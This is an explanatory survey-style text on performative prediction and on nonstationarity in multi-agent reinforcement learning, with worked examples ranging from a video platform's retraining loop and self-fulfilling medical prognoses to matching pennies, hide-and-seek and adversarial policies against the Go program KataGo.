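Machine learning researchers usually assume that data come from a fixed distribution. In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt replaced this with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed the resulting field in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

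Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data from the distribution D. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θ_S is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that θ_S brings about, that is, if θ = θ_S minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_S)). A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. We can check that a model is stable using only the data that arise under it, but to check that it is optimal we would have to know what data every other model would bring about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that arise under a stable model give no reason to change it, even if another model has lower performative risk.

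The map does not specify why the data change. People may be gaming the model, but the borrower with the higher interest rate and the drivers on the crowded road are not. The map also does not specify which part of the distribution changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A triage system may cause a covariate shift by changing which patients arrive but not how symptoms relate to illnesses. A model that flags patients likely to be readmitted may lead the hospital to give them extra care, which changes P(Y|X).

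Some drift would happen without any model, as when a hospital's patients get older, so comparing the data before and after deployment mixes this drift with the model's effect. Suppose a hospital's readmission rate falls from 20 to 15 per cent in the year after it introduces a model, while the rate at similar hospitals without one falls from 20 to 17 per cent. If the first hospital's rate would have fallen as much as the others' without the model, the model accounts for only 2 of the 5 percentage points.

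### A platform that retrains

Suppose a video platform decides how much space, θ, to give to cooking videos. If z is a user's interest in cooking, the platform gains zθ and the space costs it θ²/2, so its loss is

−zθ + θ²/2.

For any fixed group of users, this is lowest when θ equals the average of z, so θ is also a prediction of the average interest. But people who see more cooking videos become more interested in cooking, and the average of z is 1 + 0.25θ.

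The platform starts with θ = 0, measures an average interest of 1, and sets θ to 1. Average interest then rises to 1.25, so the platform sets θ to 1.25 at the next retraining and to 1.3125 at the one after that.

| Space θ | Average interest it brings about | Performative risk | Best θ for those data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 1.3125 | −0.86 | 1.3125 |
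| 4/3 | 4/3 | −0.89 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |

Retraining moves θ toward 4/3, the stable value, where the prediction equals the average interest. The performative risk is −θ + θ²/4, which is lowest at θ = 2. At that optimum, however, the platform would see an average interest of 1.5, and reducing θ to 1.5 would seem to lower the risk from −1 to −1.125. After the change, interest would fall to 1.375 and the risk would rise to about −0.94. Further retraining would bring θ back toward 4/3.

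Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing performative risk: learning, which fits the present data better, and steering, which moves the data to where the loss is lower. When the platform goes from 4/3 to 2, it loses 0.22 because the new value fits the old data worse, but it gains 0.33 because interest rises.

The gap between the stable and the optimal value depends on the loss. Half the squared error, ½(z − θ)², differs from the platform's loss only by z²/2, which does not affect the best choice of θ when the data are fixed. If θ shifts everyone's interest equally, leaving the spread of z unchanged, the squared error is lowest at 4/3, so the stable value is also optimal. The platform has a reason to go beyond 4/3 because it profits from high interest as well as from predicting interest correctly. Its loss does not include whether users are better off watching more cooking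 videos.

Finding the optimum is harder than retraining because the platform sees D(θ) only for the values of θ it has tried. But it can rule out some values without trying them. From the data collected at θ = 4/3, it can estimate how any other θ would perform if interest stayed the same. If it also knows that interest changes by at most 0.25 per unit of θ, it can work out the best case for each value. Only values between 0.89 and 2.67 could then beat 4/3, so the platform never needs to try θ = 4. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm that uses such bounds to choose which model to deploy next.

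### When retraining converges

The main theorem of the 2020 paper gives three conditions under which retraining settles down. The distribution map must be ε-sensitive, which means that the distributions for two models are at most ε times as far apart as the models' parameters. The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must be β-smooth in the data, so that moving a data point by some distance changes the gradient of the loss (its slope with respect to θ) by at most β times that distance. And it must be γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that the slope rises by at least γ per unit of θ, so the loss has a single, clearly defined minimum. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and after k rounds of retraining

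distance to the stable model ≤ (εβ/γ)^k × initial distance.

To see why, take two models whose parameters are one unit apart. The data they bring about differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss on the two data sets differ by at most εβ. Because the slope changes by at least γ per unit of θ, the minima of the two losses are at most εβ/γ apart, and retraining moves the models to those minima. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round brings the models closer together. For the platform, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance to 4/3.

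The table shows what happens if θ has a stronger effect on interest, so that the average of z is 1 + aθ with a larger a or a negative one. (The sensitivity ε is the size of a without its sign.)

| a | Retraining from 0 | Stable value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1, 1.25, 1.31, 1.33 … | 1.33, approached |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 … | None |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13 … | −2, never approached |
| −1.5 | 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63 … | 0.4, overshot by more each time |

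In the last row, people tire of cooking videos when they see many of them, and the platform overreacts each time. It could avoid this by moving only part of the way towards the value that retraining gives. Going 40 per cent of the way from 0 to 1 takes it to 0.4 in one step. For a = 1.5, smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it.

Abrupt responses also violate the condition. In the earlier loan example, where applicants who start at 60 or above would repay, a threshold of 70 is stable if everyone will add up to 10 points to reach it. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of applicants never respond. At 70, the lender sees that people with scores between 60 and 70 repay, so it lowers the threshold to 60. Many applicants who started between 50 and 60 then move up to 60 and default, so the lender raises the threshold again. If it retrains in whole points, the threshold cycles through 60, 61,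 62, 63 and 64 indefinitely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report more generally that, in the standard model of strategic response, stable models cease to exist if any positive fraction of people do not act strategically.

Recent work drops the limit on sensitivity by allowing the model to be chosen at random. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) observes that the original analysis does not cover strong performative effects, even when the data respond smoothly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves stability for arbitrary distribution maps. The proof uses no-regret algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds comes close to that of the best single choice in hindsight. If such an algorithm has deployed 1,000 models, picking one of them at random is approximately stable, and the approximation improves with the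 number of rounds. As with any stable model, the performative risk may still be far from the lowest possible.

### Can anyone predict social events?

Economists argued about performative predictions long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to a sufficiently authoritative published forecast in ways that made it wrong. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (on prices) and Herbert Simon (on elections) replied that forecasters can account for the effect of publishing a forecast.

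Suppose that a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote without any forecast, and that a published forecast of ŷ changes the result to

y = 0.60 − 0.25 × (ŷ − 0.50),

because some voters prefer to support the underdog. A forecast of 60 per cent would lead to a result of 57.5 per cent and so be wrong. A forecast of 58 per cent leads to a result of exactly 58 per cent.

A forecast ŷ that matches its own result R(ŷ) exists whenever R is continuous. Since the result lies between 0 and 1, the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when it is 1, so it must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1. The argument does not show how to find that forecast without knowing R, and it fails if R jumps. Suppose drivers take a road if the forecast chance of a jam is below 50 per cent and otherwise avoid it. The road is then jammed after every forecast below 50 per cent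 and clear after every other forecast, so no forecast is right.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) closes both gaps when predictions influence only the outcome, not the features. Its method needs no knowledge of R and works even if R jumps, as long as outcomes are bounded. It produces a randomised predictor that passes a chosen collection of tests, such as whether its forecasts are right on average for each of several groups. With n observations, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many observations make it ten times smaller.

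The road forecaster could choose at random each day between forecasts of 49 and 51 per cent. The road would be jammed on half the days, and the forecasts would average 50 per cent. They would look almost perfectly accurate under any test that treats 49 and 51 per cent as nearly the same. But a test that separated them would show that the road is always jammed after a forecast of 49 per cent and never after one of 51. Whether a forecast counts as accurate therefore depends on the tests used.

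Perdomo also proves that passing such tests makes a predictor performatively stable under squared error, but that a predictor can pass every test and still have the highest possible performative risk. Suppose, as an extreme case, that depositors believe whatever they read about a bank, so that a forecast that it will fail with probability p makes it fail with exactly that probability. Every forecast is then correct, but the expected squared error, p(1 − p), is highest at 50 per cent, where the forecast gives no indication of whether the bank will fail. The error is zero at both 0 and 100 per cent, so forecasters who care only about accuracy have no reason to prefer a forecast of 0, which the bank survives, to a forecast of 100, which makes it fail.

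### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Doctors use predictions to choose treatments, and the treatments change the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, so the hospital stops treating them, even though their tumours respond best to radiation.

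Hospitals often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, with ties counting half. The table adds invented numbers to the radiotherapy case and compares it with the case of a drug that halves heart attack risk. Each case has two groups of 1,000 patients.

| | Radiotherapy, before | Radiotherapy, after | Heart drug, before | Heart drug, after |
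|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets treatment | Everyone | Slow tumours only | Nobody | High-risk patients only |
| Outcome predicted | Survival | Survival | Heart attack | Heart attack |
| Rate with fast tumours or high risk | 40% | 20% | 30% | 15% |
| Rate with slow tumours or low risk | 60% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Using the radiotherapy model causes 200 additional deaths, and its AUC rises because the patients it predicted would die are now more likely to die. Using the heart model prevents 150 heart attacks, and its AUC falls. A hospital that kept models whose AUC held up and withdrew the others would keep the harmful model and withdraw the beneficial one.

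A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that a fifth of the patients given a 20 per cent chance have the outcome. If using the model changes outcomes, for better or worse, its old predictions no longer match the new rates. A calibration check would therefore show that something had changed, but not whether patients were better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment stays the same or changing it has no effect on the outcome. Perfect calibration both before and after deployment therefore indicates that the model made no difference to outcomes.

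Retraining would remove even this warning. The radiotherapy model, fitted to the new data, would predict 20 per cent survival for fast tumours and 60 per cent for slow ones. The hospital would keep treating only the slow ones, and the predictions would be exactly right. The model would be performatively stable, but 200 more patients in every such group would die than before the hospital used it.

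These results come from theory and simulation, not from patients' records. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or nobody. In the simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects. The premise is realistic, since doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid burdening patients who have poor prospects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to a random selection of care-givers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients. They also suggest predicting each patient's outcome with and without treatment. In the example, such a model would predict that radiotherapy raises survival from 20 to 40 per cent for fast tumours and does not change it for slow ones.

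### How search results direct clicks

A search engine that ranks a page first in effect predicts that users want it, and they may click on it because it comes first. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this effect with a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before participants saw them. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after data cleaning, nearly all on Google.

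In Google's order, the first result received 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, it received 24 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent of its traffic. Swapping it with the third lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, a lower position together with the usual advertisements and boxes reduced the result's clicks by 66 per cent, though such pages made up only 3.2 per cent of the data.

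Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. If a search engine ranked pages by clicks, the clicks would therefore support each of these orders, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of them as close to performatively stable. But the orders were not equally good, because Google's original first result received more clicks at the top than the other results did when they were placed there. This suggests that Google's order reflects relevance as well as habit.

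The experiment was designed to estimate performative power, which measures how far a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithm. Performative power is the largest average effect that any change available to the firm would have on the people affected. If the outcome is whether a user clicks the page that normally comes first, the swap alone shows that Google's performative power is at least 0.19. Under certain conditions, what a firm can gain by steering is at most proportional to its performative power. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none.

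The question matters in competition law. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for demoting rival shopping services and promoting its own, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission's case contained a similar estimate for Britain of the effect of moving a result down two places. This agreement is reassuring because the researchers had recruited their 85 participants personally, so the sample was not representative.

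### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Some predictions are meant to prompt action that makes them wrong. From 2012 to 2023, the state of Wisconsin calculated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, so that schools could help those at risk. If the help worked, pupils given a low chance would finish on time more often than predicted.

Measuring such an effect is difficult because the prediction depends on the pupil's record. Suppose a pupil's record gives a score of x, the published prediction ŷ is also x, and pupils with that score graduate at the rate x. Both y = x, in which the prediction has no effect, and y = 0.6x + 0.4ŷ, in which it has a large effect, fit these data perfectly. To distinguish them, we need pupils with similar records but different predictions. Wisconsin's system provided them by sorting continuous scores into risk categories. Pupils just above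 and just below a cut-off have nearly identical scores, but their schools see different labels.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) applied this comparison to nearly a decade of data on more than 200,000 students. The system ranked students well. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. Moving a student into a higher risk category raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 per cent, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a useful one. The comparison covers only students near a cut-off, and students at much higher risk may have benefited more or less.

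Schools may not have known what to do with the warnings. About two thirds of districts used the system regularly, but when Perdomo and colleagues looked only at schools that did, the estimate was still inconclusive. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state gave schools no set rules for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. In an earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools in three Midwestern states, chronic absence had fallen slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades had not changed.

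If the warnings changed little, D(θ) was nearly constant, which would explain both how the system could stay accurate and why it did not achieve its purpose. Better predictions might not have helped. Perdomo and colleagues found that information about schools and districts alone would have identified an equally suitable group of students for extra help. A tenth of the state's dropouts came from five schools.

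### Environments with a memory

The framework assumes that the distribution map has no memory, which means, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The search experiment relied on a similar assumption, that rearranging one page of results does not affect how people respond to the next. Partly for this reason, the experiment made only small changes. According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a test on Bing in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users noticed that the results had become worse. The search experiment therefore measures immediate effects, not the effects of demoting useful pages for a year.

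In stateful versions of the framework, the next distribution depends on the present one as well as on the model. Suppose interest in cooking videos moves only a fifth of the way each month towards 1 + 0.25θ. If the platform goes from θ = 0 to θ = 2, average interest after a month is 1.1 rather than the eventual 1.5, and the risk is −0.2, compared with −0.55 for θ = 1. A one-month trial would therefore favour θ = 1, although θ = 2 has the lower risk from the fifth month onwards.

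A slow response from users also affects whether retraining converges. With a = 0.25 and monthly retraining, the platform still approaches 4/3, but each month removes only 15 per cent of the remaining distance instead of 75 per cent. With a = −1.5, retraining previously overshot by more each time, but now it halves the distance to 0.4 every month because users react too slowly for the platform to overshoot. With a = 1.5, θ and interest still grow without limit, but more slowly.

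In this example, any θ that the platform keeps for long enough leads to the same interest, whatever it tried before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a version by Brown and others in which the aim is to do well on the data that eventually result from keeping a model. Retraining again converges if the environment is not too sensitive. In practice, though, earlier models may have lasting effects. The survey also mentions a model in which inaccurate predictions make people trust the forecaster less, so that they respond less to later ones. No single map D(θ) can describe such people, because the same prediction has different effects before and after they lose trust. In the election example, if voters who have seen several wrong forecasts respond only a fifth as strongly, a forecast of 58 per cent, which used to come true, now leads to a result of 59.6 per cent.

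## Learners that adapt to one another

In the previous examples, a video platform retrained on data from users whose interests it had changed, but only the platform was learning. Two robots in one warehouse, or two trading programs in one market, may both be learning, and each one's progress changes the problem the other has to solve. For each learner, the rules of the environment effectively change over time, which researchers call nonstationarity. It can prevent the learners' behavior from ever stabilizing. It also means that a program with an excellent record against past opponents can lose badly to a new one.

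### From one learner to two

In reinforcement learning, an agent in a state s takes an action a, receives a reward, and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Its policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Q-learning, a common method, uses experience to estimate the expected return from each action in each state. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters in small steps in the direction that raises the expected return.

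If a second agent takes an action b at the same time, the next state depends on both actions, so the environment's rule is P(s′|s,a,b). An agent that ignores b meets only an average over what the other agent does:

P₁(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π₂(b|s) · P(s′|s,a,b).

Suppose two robots share a narrow doorway, and each can get through only if the other is not entering at the same moment. If the second robot enters 20 per cent of the time, the first robot's attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the second robot learns to enter 60 per cent of the time, the first robot's success rate falls to 40 per cent, although the doorway is the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change even if its own policy and the environment stay fixed.

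The second robot's policy also depends on the first one's. If the first robot rarely uses the doorway, the second learns to enter freely, and if the first is always there, the second learns to wait. By the causal definition of an agent given earlier, each policy is a decision rule that responds to the other, so mechanism edges run in both directions.

### What one learner could rely on

Proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy assume that the reward and the next state depend only on the present state and action, through a rule that does not change. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an overview of the theory, notes that this assumption fails when several agents learn at once. Agents that ignore this and learn independently may never converge outside some special settings, though they sometimes do well in practice. The assumption holds again if the other agents stop learning.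 According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), they can even act at random, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

Nonstationarity also makes old data unreliable. Many programs store their experience and learn from it repeatedly, which makes deep Q-learning (Q-learning with neural networks) more stable. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) explain that stored experience can no longer be reused in a straightforward way, because the other agents had different policies when the records were made. If half of the first robot's records date from before the second robot changed, the first robot would estimate a success rate of 60 per cent, although the present rate is 40 per cent.

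Policy gradients are also difficult to use because an agent's reward depends on what the other agents happened to do. Suppose ten agents each press a button with probability one half and receive a reward only if all ten press. Only about one attempt in 1,000 produces a reward to learn from, and each additional agent halves that fraction.

An environment can also drift independently of other learners, as when a warehouse floor gets slippery in winter. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that both kinds of change can occur together. An experimenter can tell them apart by rerunning the same period with a different policy for the first robot. The floor would get slippery on the same dates, but the second robot would learn something else. Other agents' learning is more orderly than random noise, as the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement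 Learning* (2023) points out, so an agent can try to predict it.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Let u be player 1's bias, the probability of showing heads minus the probability of showing tails, and let v be player 2's. Player 1's expected gain is uv and player 2's is −uv. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing alone, is u = v = 0.

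Suppose both players use policy gradients with a step size of 0.1. The slope of player 1's gain with respect to u is v, and the slope of player 2's gain with respect to v is −u, so

new u = u + 0.1v
new v = v − 0.1u.

Squaring and adding these gives 1.01 × (u² + v²), so each step increases the players' distance from the equilibrium by about 0.5 per cent. The table shows what happens if player 1 starts with a bias of 0.1 and player 2 with none.

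| Step | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Better for player 1 | Better for player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53.6% | 46.3% | Tails | Tails |
| 24 | 45.9% | 46.2% | Tails | Heads |
| 40 | 46.0% | 54.6% | Heads | Heads |
| 56 | 55.0% | 54.3% | Heads | Tails |

The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and each player's better action changes twice per circle. After about 463 steps, their distance from the equilibrium has grown from 0.1 to 1. Every step improves a player's result against the opponent's present policy, but by the time the change takes effect, the opponent has changed its policy too. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns of such endless cycles of adaptation.

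Smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it. With a step size of 0.01, the same growth takes about 46,000 steps. If the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, the distance stops growing, but they keep circling.

In the original game, the swings in the players' biases grow because each player's bias feeds the other's. Drift would not make them grow. Suppose player 2's bias swings between −0.1 and 0.1 every 63 steps, whatever player 1 does. Player 1's bias then swings too, but its swings don't get larger.

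### Critics that see every action

Lowe and colleagues observe that P(s′|s,a,b), the probability of the next state given the current state and both agents' actions, stays the same while the policies change. In matching pennies, the average value of showing heads depends on the opponent's bias, but player 1 always wins 1 point for heads against heads and always loses 1 for heads against tails. An agent that records both actions can therefore keep learning from old games.

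The method is a form of actor-critic learning, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the return they will bring. During training, each agent's critic receives the actions of all agents and, in the simplest version, all their observations. Each actor is adjusted to favour actions that its critic estimates will bring higher returns. After training, only the actors are used, and each needs just its own agent's observations.

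In one test, a speaker could see which of three coloured landmarks was the target. A listener had to go to it but could see only the landmarks and the speaker's signals. Pairs trained with the shared information reached the target 84 per cent of the time. The same kind of method with separate critics succeeded 32 per cent of the time, and four other methods 14 to 25 per cent. Lowe and colleagues suggest that separate learners fail because their feedback is inconsistent. If the speaker gives the right signal but the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker is still penalised.

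The method requires someone to collect every agent's observations and actions during training, which is easy in a simulation but unlikely between competing firms. Agents can instead estimate each other's policies from their behaviour, and this worked equally well in the speaker test. The critic's input also grows with the number of agents.

Better estimates do not remove the cycle, however. In matching pennies, a perfect critic would give player 1 the slope v and player 2 the slope −u. The players were already using these slopes, so they would still spiral outward.

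### Anticipating the other player's step

Player 1 could avoid the spiral by considering how player 2 will react. If player 1 leans towards heads, player 2 will shift towards tails, which costs player 1 points. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, add this effect to the ordinary policy gradient. Their agents maximise the return they expect after the opponent has taken one learning step. If V₁ and V₂ are the two players' expected returns and both step sizes are 0.1, player 1 changes u by

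0.1 × (slope of V₁ in u) + 0.01 × (slope of V₁ in v) × (change in the slope of V₂ in v per unit of u).

In matching pennies, the three quantities in brackets are v, u and −1, so player 1's step is 0.1v − 0.01u. By the same rule, player 2's step is −0.1u − 0.01v. The added terms pull both players towards zero, so their distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per step. It falls to a tenth of its starting value in about 463 steps, the same number it took to grow tenfold without these terms. If only player 1 anticipates, the inward pull cancels the outward drift, and the players circle the equilibrium at a constant average distance.

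Foerster and colleagues tested a repeated version in which players could react to the previous round. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, ordinary learners never ended up playing the equilibrium, while learners that anticipated each other did so 98.8 per cent of the time. Both kinds had an average reward of zero, so the difference did not show in the average.

Another test used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Ordinary learners mostly defected and lost 1.98 points per round. Learners that anticipated each other lost 1.06, and 81 per cent of the time they learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

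The basic version of the method requires knowledge of the opponent's parameters and of how its return depends on them. It also assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner that takes one small gradient step. This assumption is wrong for both players when they anticipate each other's learning, although the method still worked. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents that knew each other's parameters cooperated, by picking up coins of their own colour, about 80 per cent of the time. Agents that had to infer the parameters from behaviour cooperated about 60 per cent of the time.

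Anticipation could lead to an arms race in which each player tries to look one step further ahead than the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing an anticipating opponent lost 1.04 points per round when it looked equally far ahead and 1.17 when it looked further, so it had no reason to look further. Foerster and colleagues caution that an opponent using a different kind of search might still exploit their learners.

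### Training against a population

Another remedy is to hold the opponents still. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues describe one way to do this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Each player has a growing collection of policies. In every round, the method

1. plays all the collected policies against each other and records the results in a table,
2. uses the table to decide how often each policy should be used,
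3. trains a new policy for each player against opponents drawn from that mixture, which do not learn in the meantime, and
4. adds the new policies to the collections.

Because the opponents are fixed during step 3, the environment is stationary and any method for a single learner applies. Suppose both players of matching pennies start by always showing heads. Player 2's best response is to always show tails. Once player 2 has both policies and prefers tails, player 1's best response is to always show tails too. Both players then have both policies, and the equilibrium is to mix them half and half. If each player had trained only against the opponent's latest policy, they would have kept switching forever.

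For two players, an exact version of this procedure eventually reaches an equilibrium, but it may have to collect every possible strategy first. In practice, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses. The table of results also grows quickly. If each player has ten policies, two players have 100 combinations and five have 100,000. Lanctot and colleagues therefore developed an approximate version that does not store the table.

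Lanctot and colleagues used it to study a problem independent learners have with unfamiliar partners. In a game of laser tag, two agents earned points by tagging each other. They trained several pairs identically except for their random starting points, then swapped partners between pairs. The table shows the two players' total reward on three maps.

| | Independent, own partner | Independent, swapped | Population, own partner | Population, swapped |
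|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 26.6 |
| Medium map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| Large map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 18.7 | 15.9 |

Independent learners lost between 34 and 72 per cent of their reward when paired with an agent from another pair. Agents trained against a population lost between 5.5 and 15 per cent, though on two of the maps they earned slightly less with their own partners than independent learners did with theirs. In games where agents only had to collect apples or find a path, swapping partners made almost no difference, presumably because those games required little coordination.

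The new partners had the same kind of training as the old ones, so the experiment is a mild test. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, observes that the training population determines which opponents an agent learns to handle. Some later methods therefore broaden that population, for example by including partners at different stages of learning or with simulated human biases.

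### Hide-and-seek

Researchers also use co-adaptation on purpose, because an opponent that improves keeps posing harder problems. In self-play, for example, a program trains against copies of itself. This method produced a strong backgammon program in the 1990s and later programs for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, applied it to hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers moved among walls, boxes and ramps, which they could push and lock in place. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game. Neither team received a reward for using the objects.

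At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders learned to move the ramps far away and lock them. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulation let them move a box while standing on it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

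The physics stayed the same, but a shelter that was safe after 50 million games was no longer safe after 105 million. The reward did not show this progress clearly because it depends on how well one team does against the other. It can stay level while both improve, and the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered how to stop the box riders. Smaller teams often lacked the time to lock every box. Ratings such as Elo, which compare players by their results, can show whether agents beat their earlier versions but not whether they have learned something new.

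Baker and colleagues thought this environment would probably not produce more than these six strategies, and fewer appeared when they varied the layout less. They then retrained the agents on five other tasks to see whether what the agents had learned was useful elsewhere. On three of them, the agents did slightly better than agents trained from scratch or rewarded for exploring, but on the other two they did not.

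### Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

Ideal self-play would end at an equilibrium, where no opponent could do better than the rules of the game allow. Self-play had made Go programs far stronger than any human, so Go seemed a promising place to find players close to that ideal. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, by training an attacker that learned only from games against a frozen copy of it.

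The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another attacker. This one led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It was trained with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

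Both attackers lose to human amateurs but beat KataGo by making it blunder. Human experts have also learned to play the ring attack. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the attackers, and the attackers beat KataGo, so no single ranking of strength fits all three results.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to its training. By May 2023, the program, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1 per cent of games, according to the project's web page, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But an attacker that received further training won 47 per cent of its games against a network from that month that searched 4,096 positions per move.

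Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developer's continued training on hand-made positions. The second was a nine-round arms race, in each round of which they trained the defender against the latest attacker, then a new attacker against the defender. The third was to replace KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives the share of games each defended program lost, with the number of positions it searched per move in brackets. Searching about 64 positions per move is enough to make KataGo superhuman.

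| Defence | Lost to earlier attackers | Lost to newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | 0% | 91% (512), 65% (4,096) |
| Arms race of nine rounds | A few per cent | 81% (512), 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Where the table shows two results for new attackers, each comes from a different attacker. One attacker that beat the first defence used a new trick to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason. Nearly all the others used variations of the ring. To a human, these variations look much alike and are about equally easy to stop, but a defence against one did not reliably work against the next. After the developer also added positions from the newer attacks, another attacker won 56 per cent of games against the network of May 2024, even when the network searched 65,536 positions per move.

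The defences made attacks harder. After the arms race, an attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute won 81 per cent of games, but it won only 4 per cent once the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. Each side also kept its gains, since the later defenders beat all the earlier attackers. The arms race was slow because finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them.

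Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a different type of network had it too. A program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter positions that those copies would avoid, much as the laser tag agents had never encountered a partner from another pair. They suggest training against a population as one possible remedy but did not test it.

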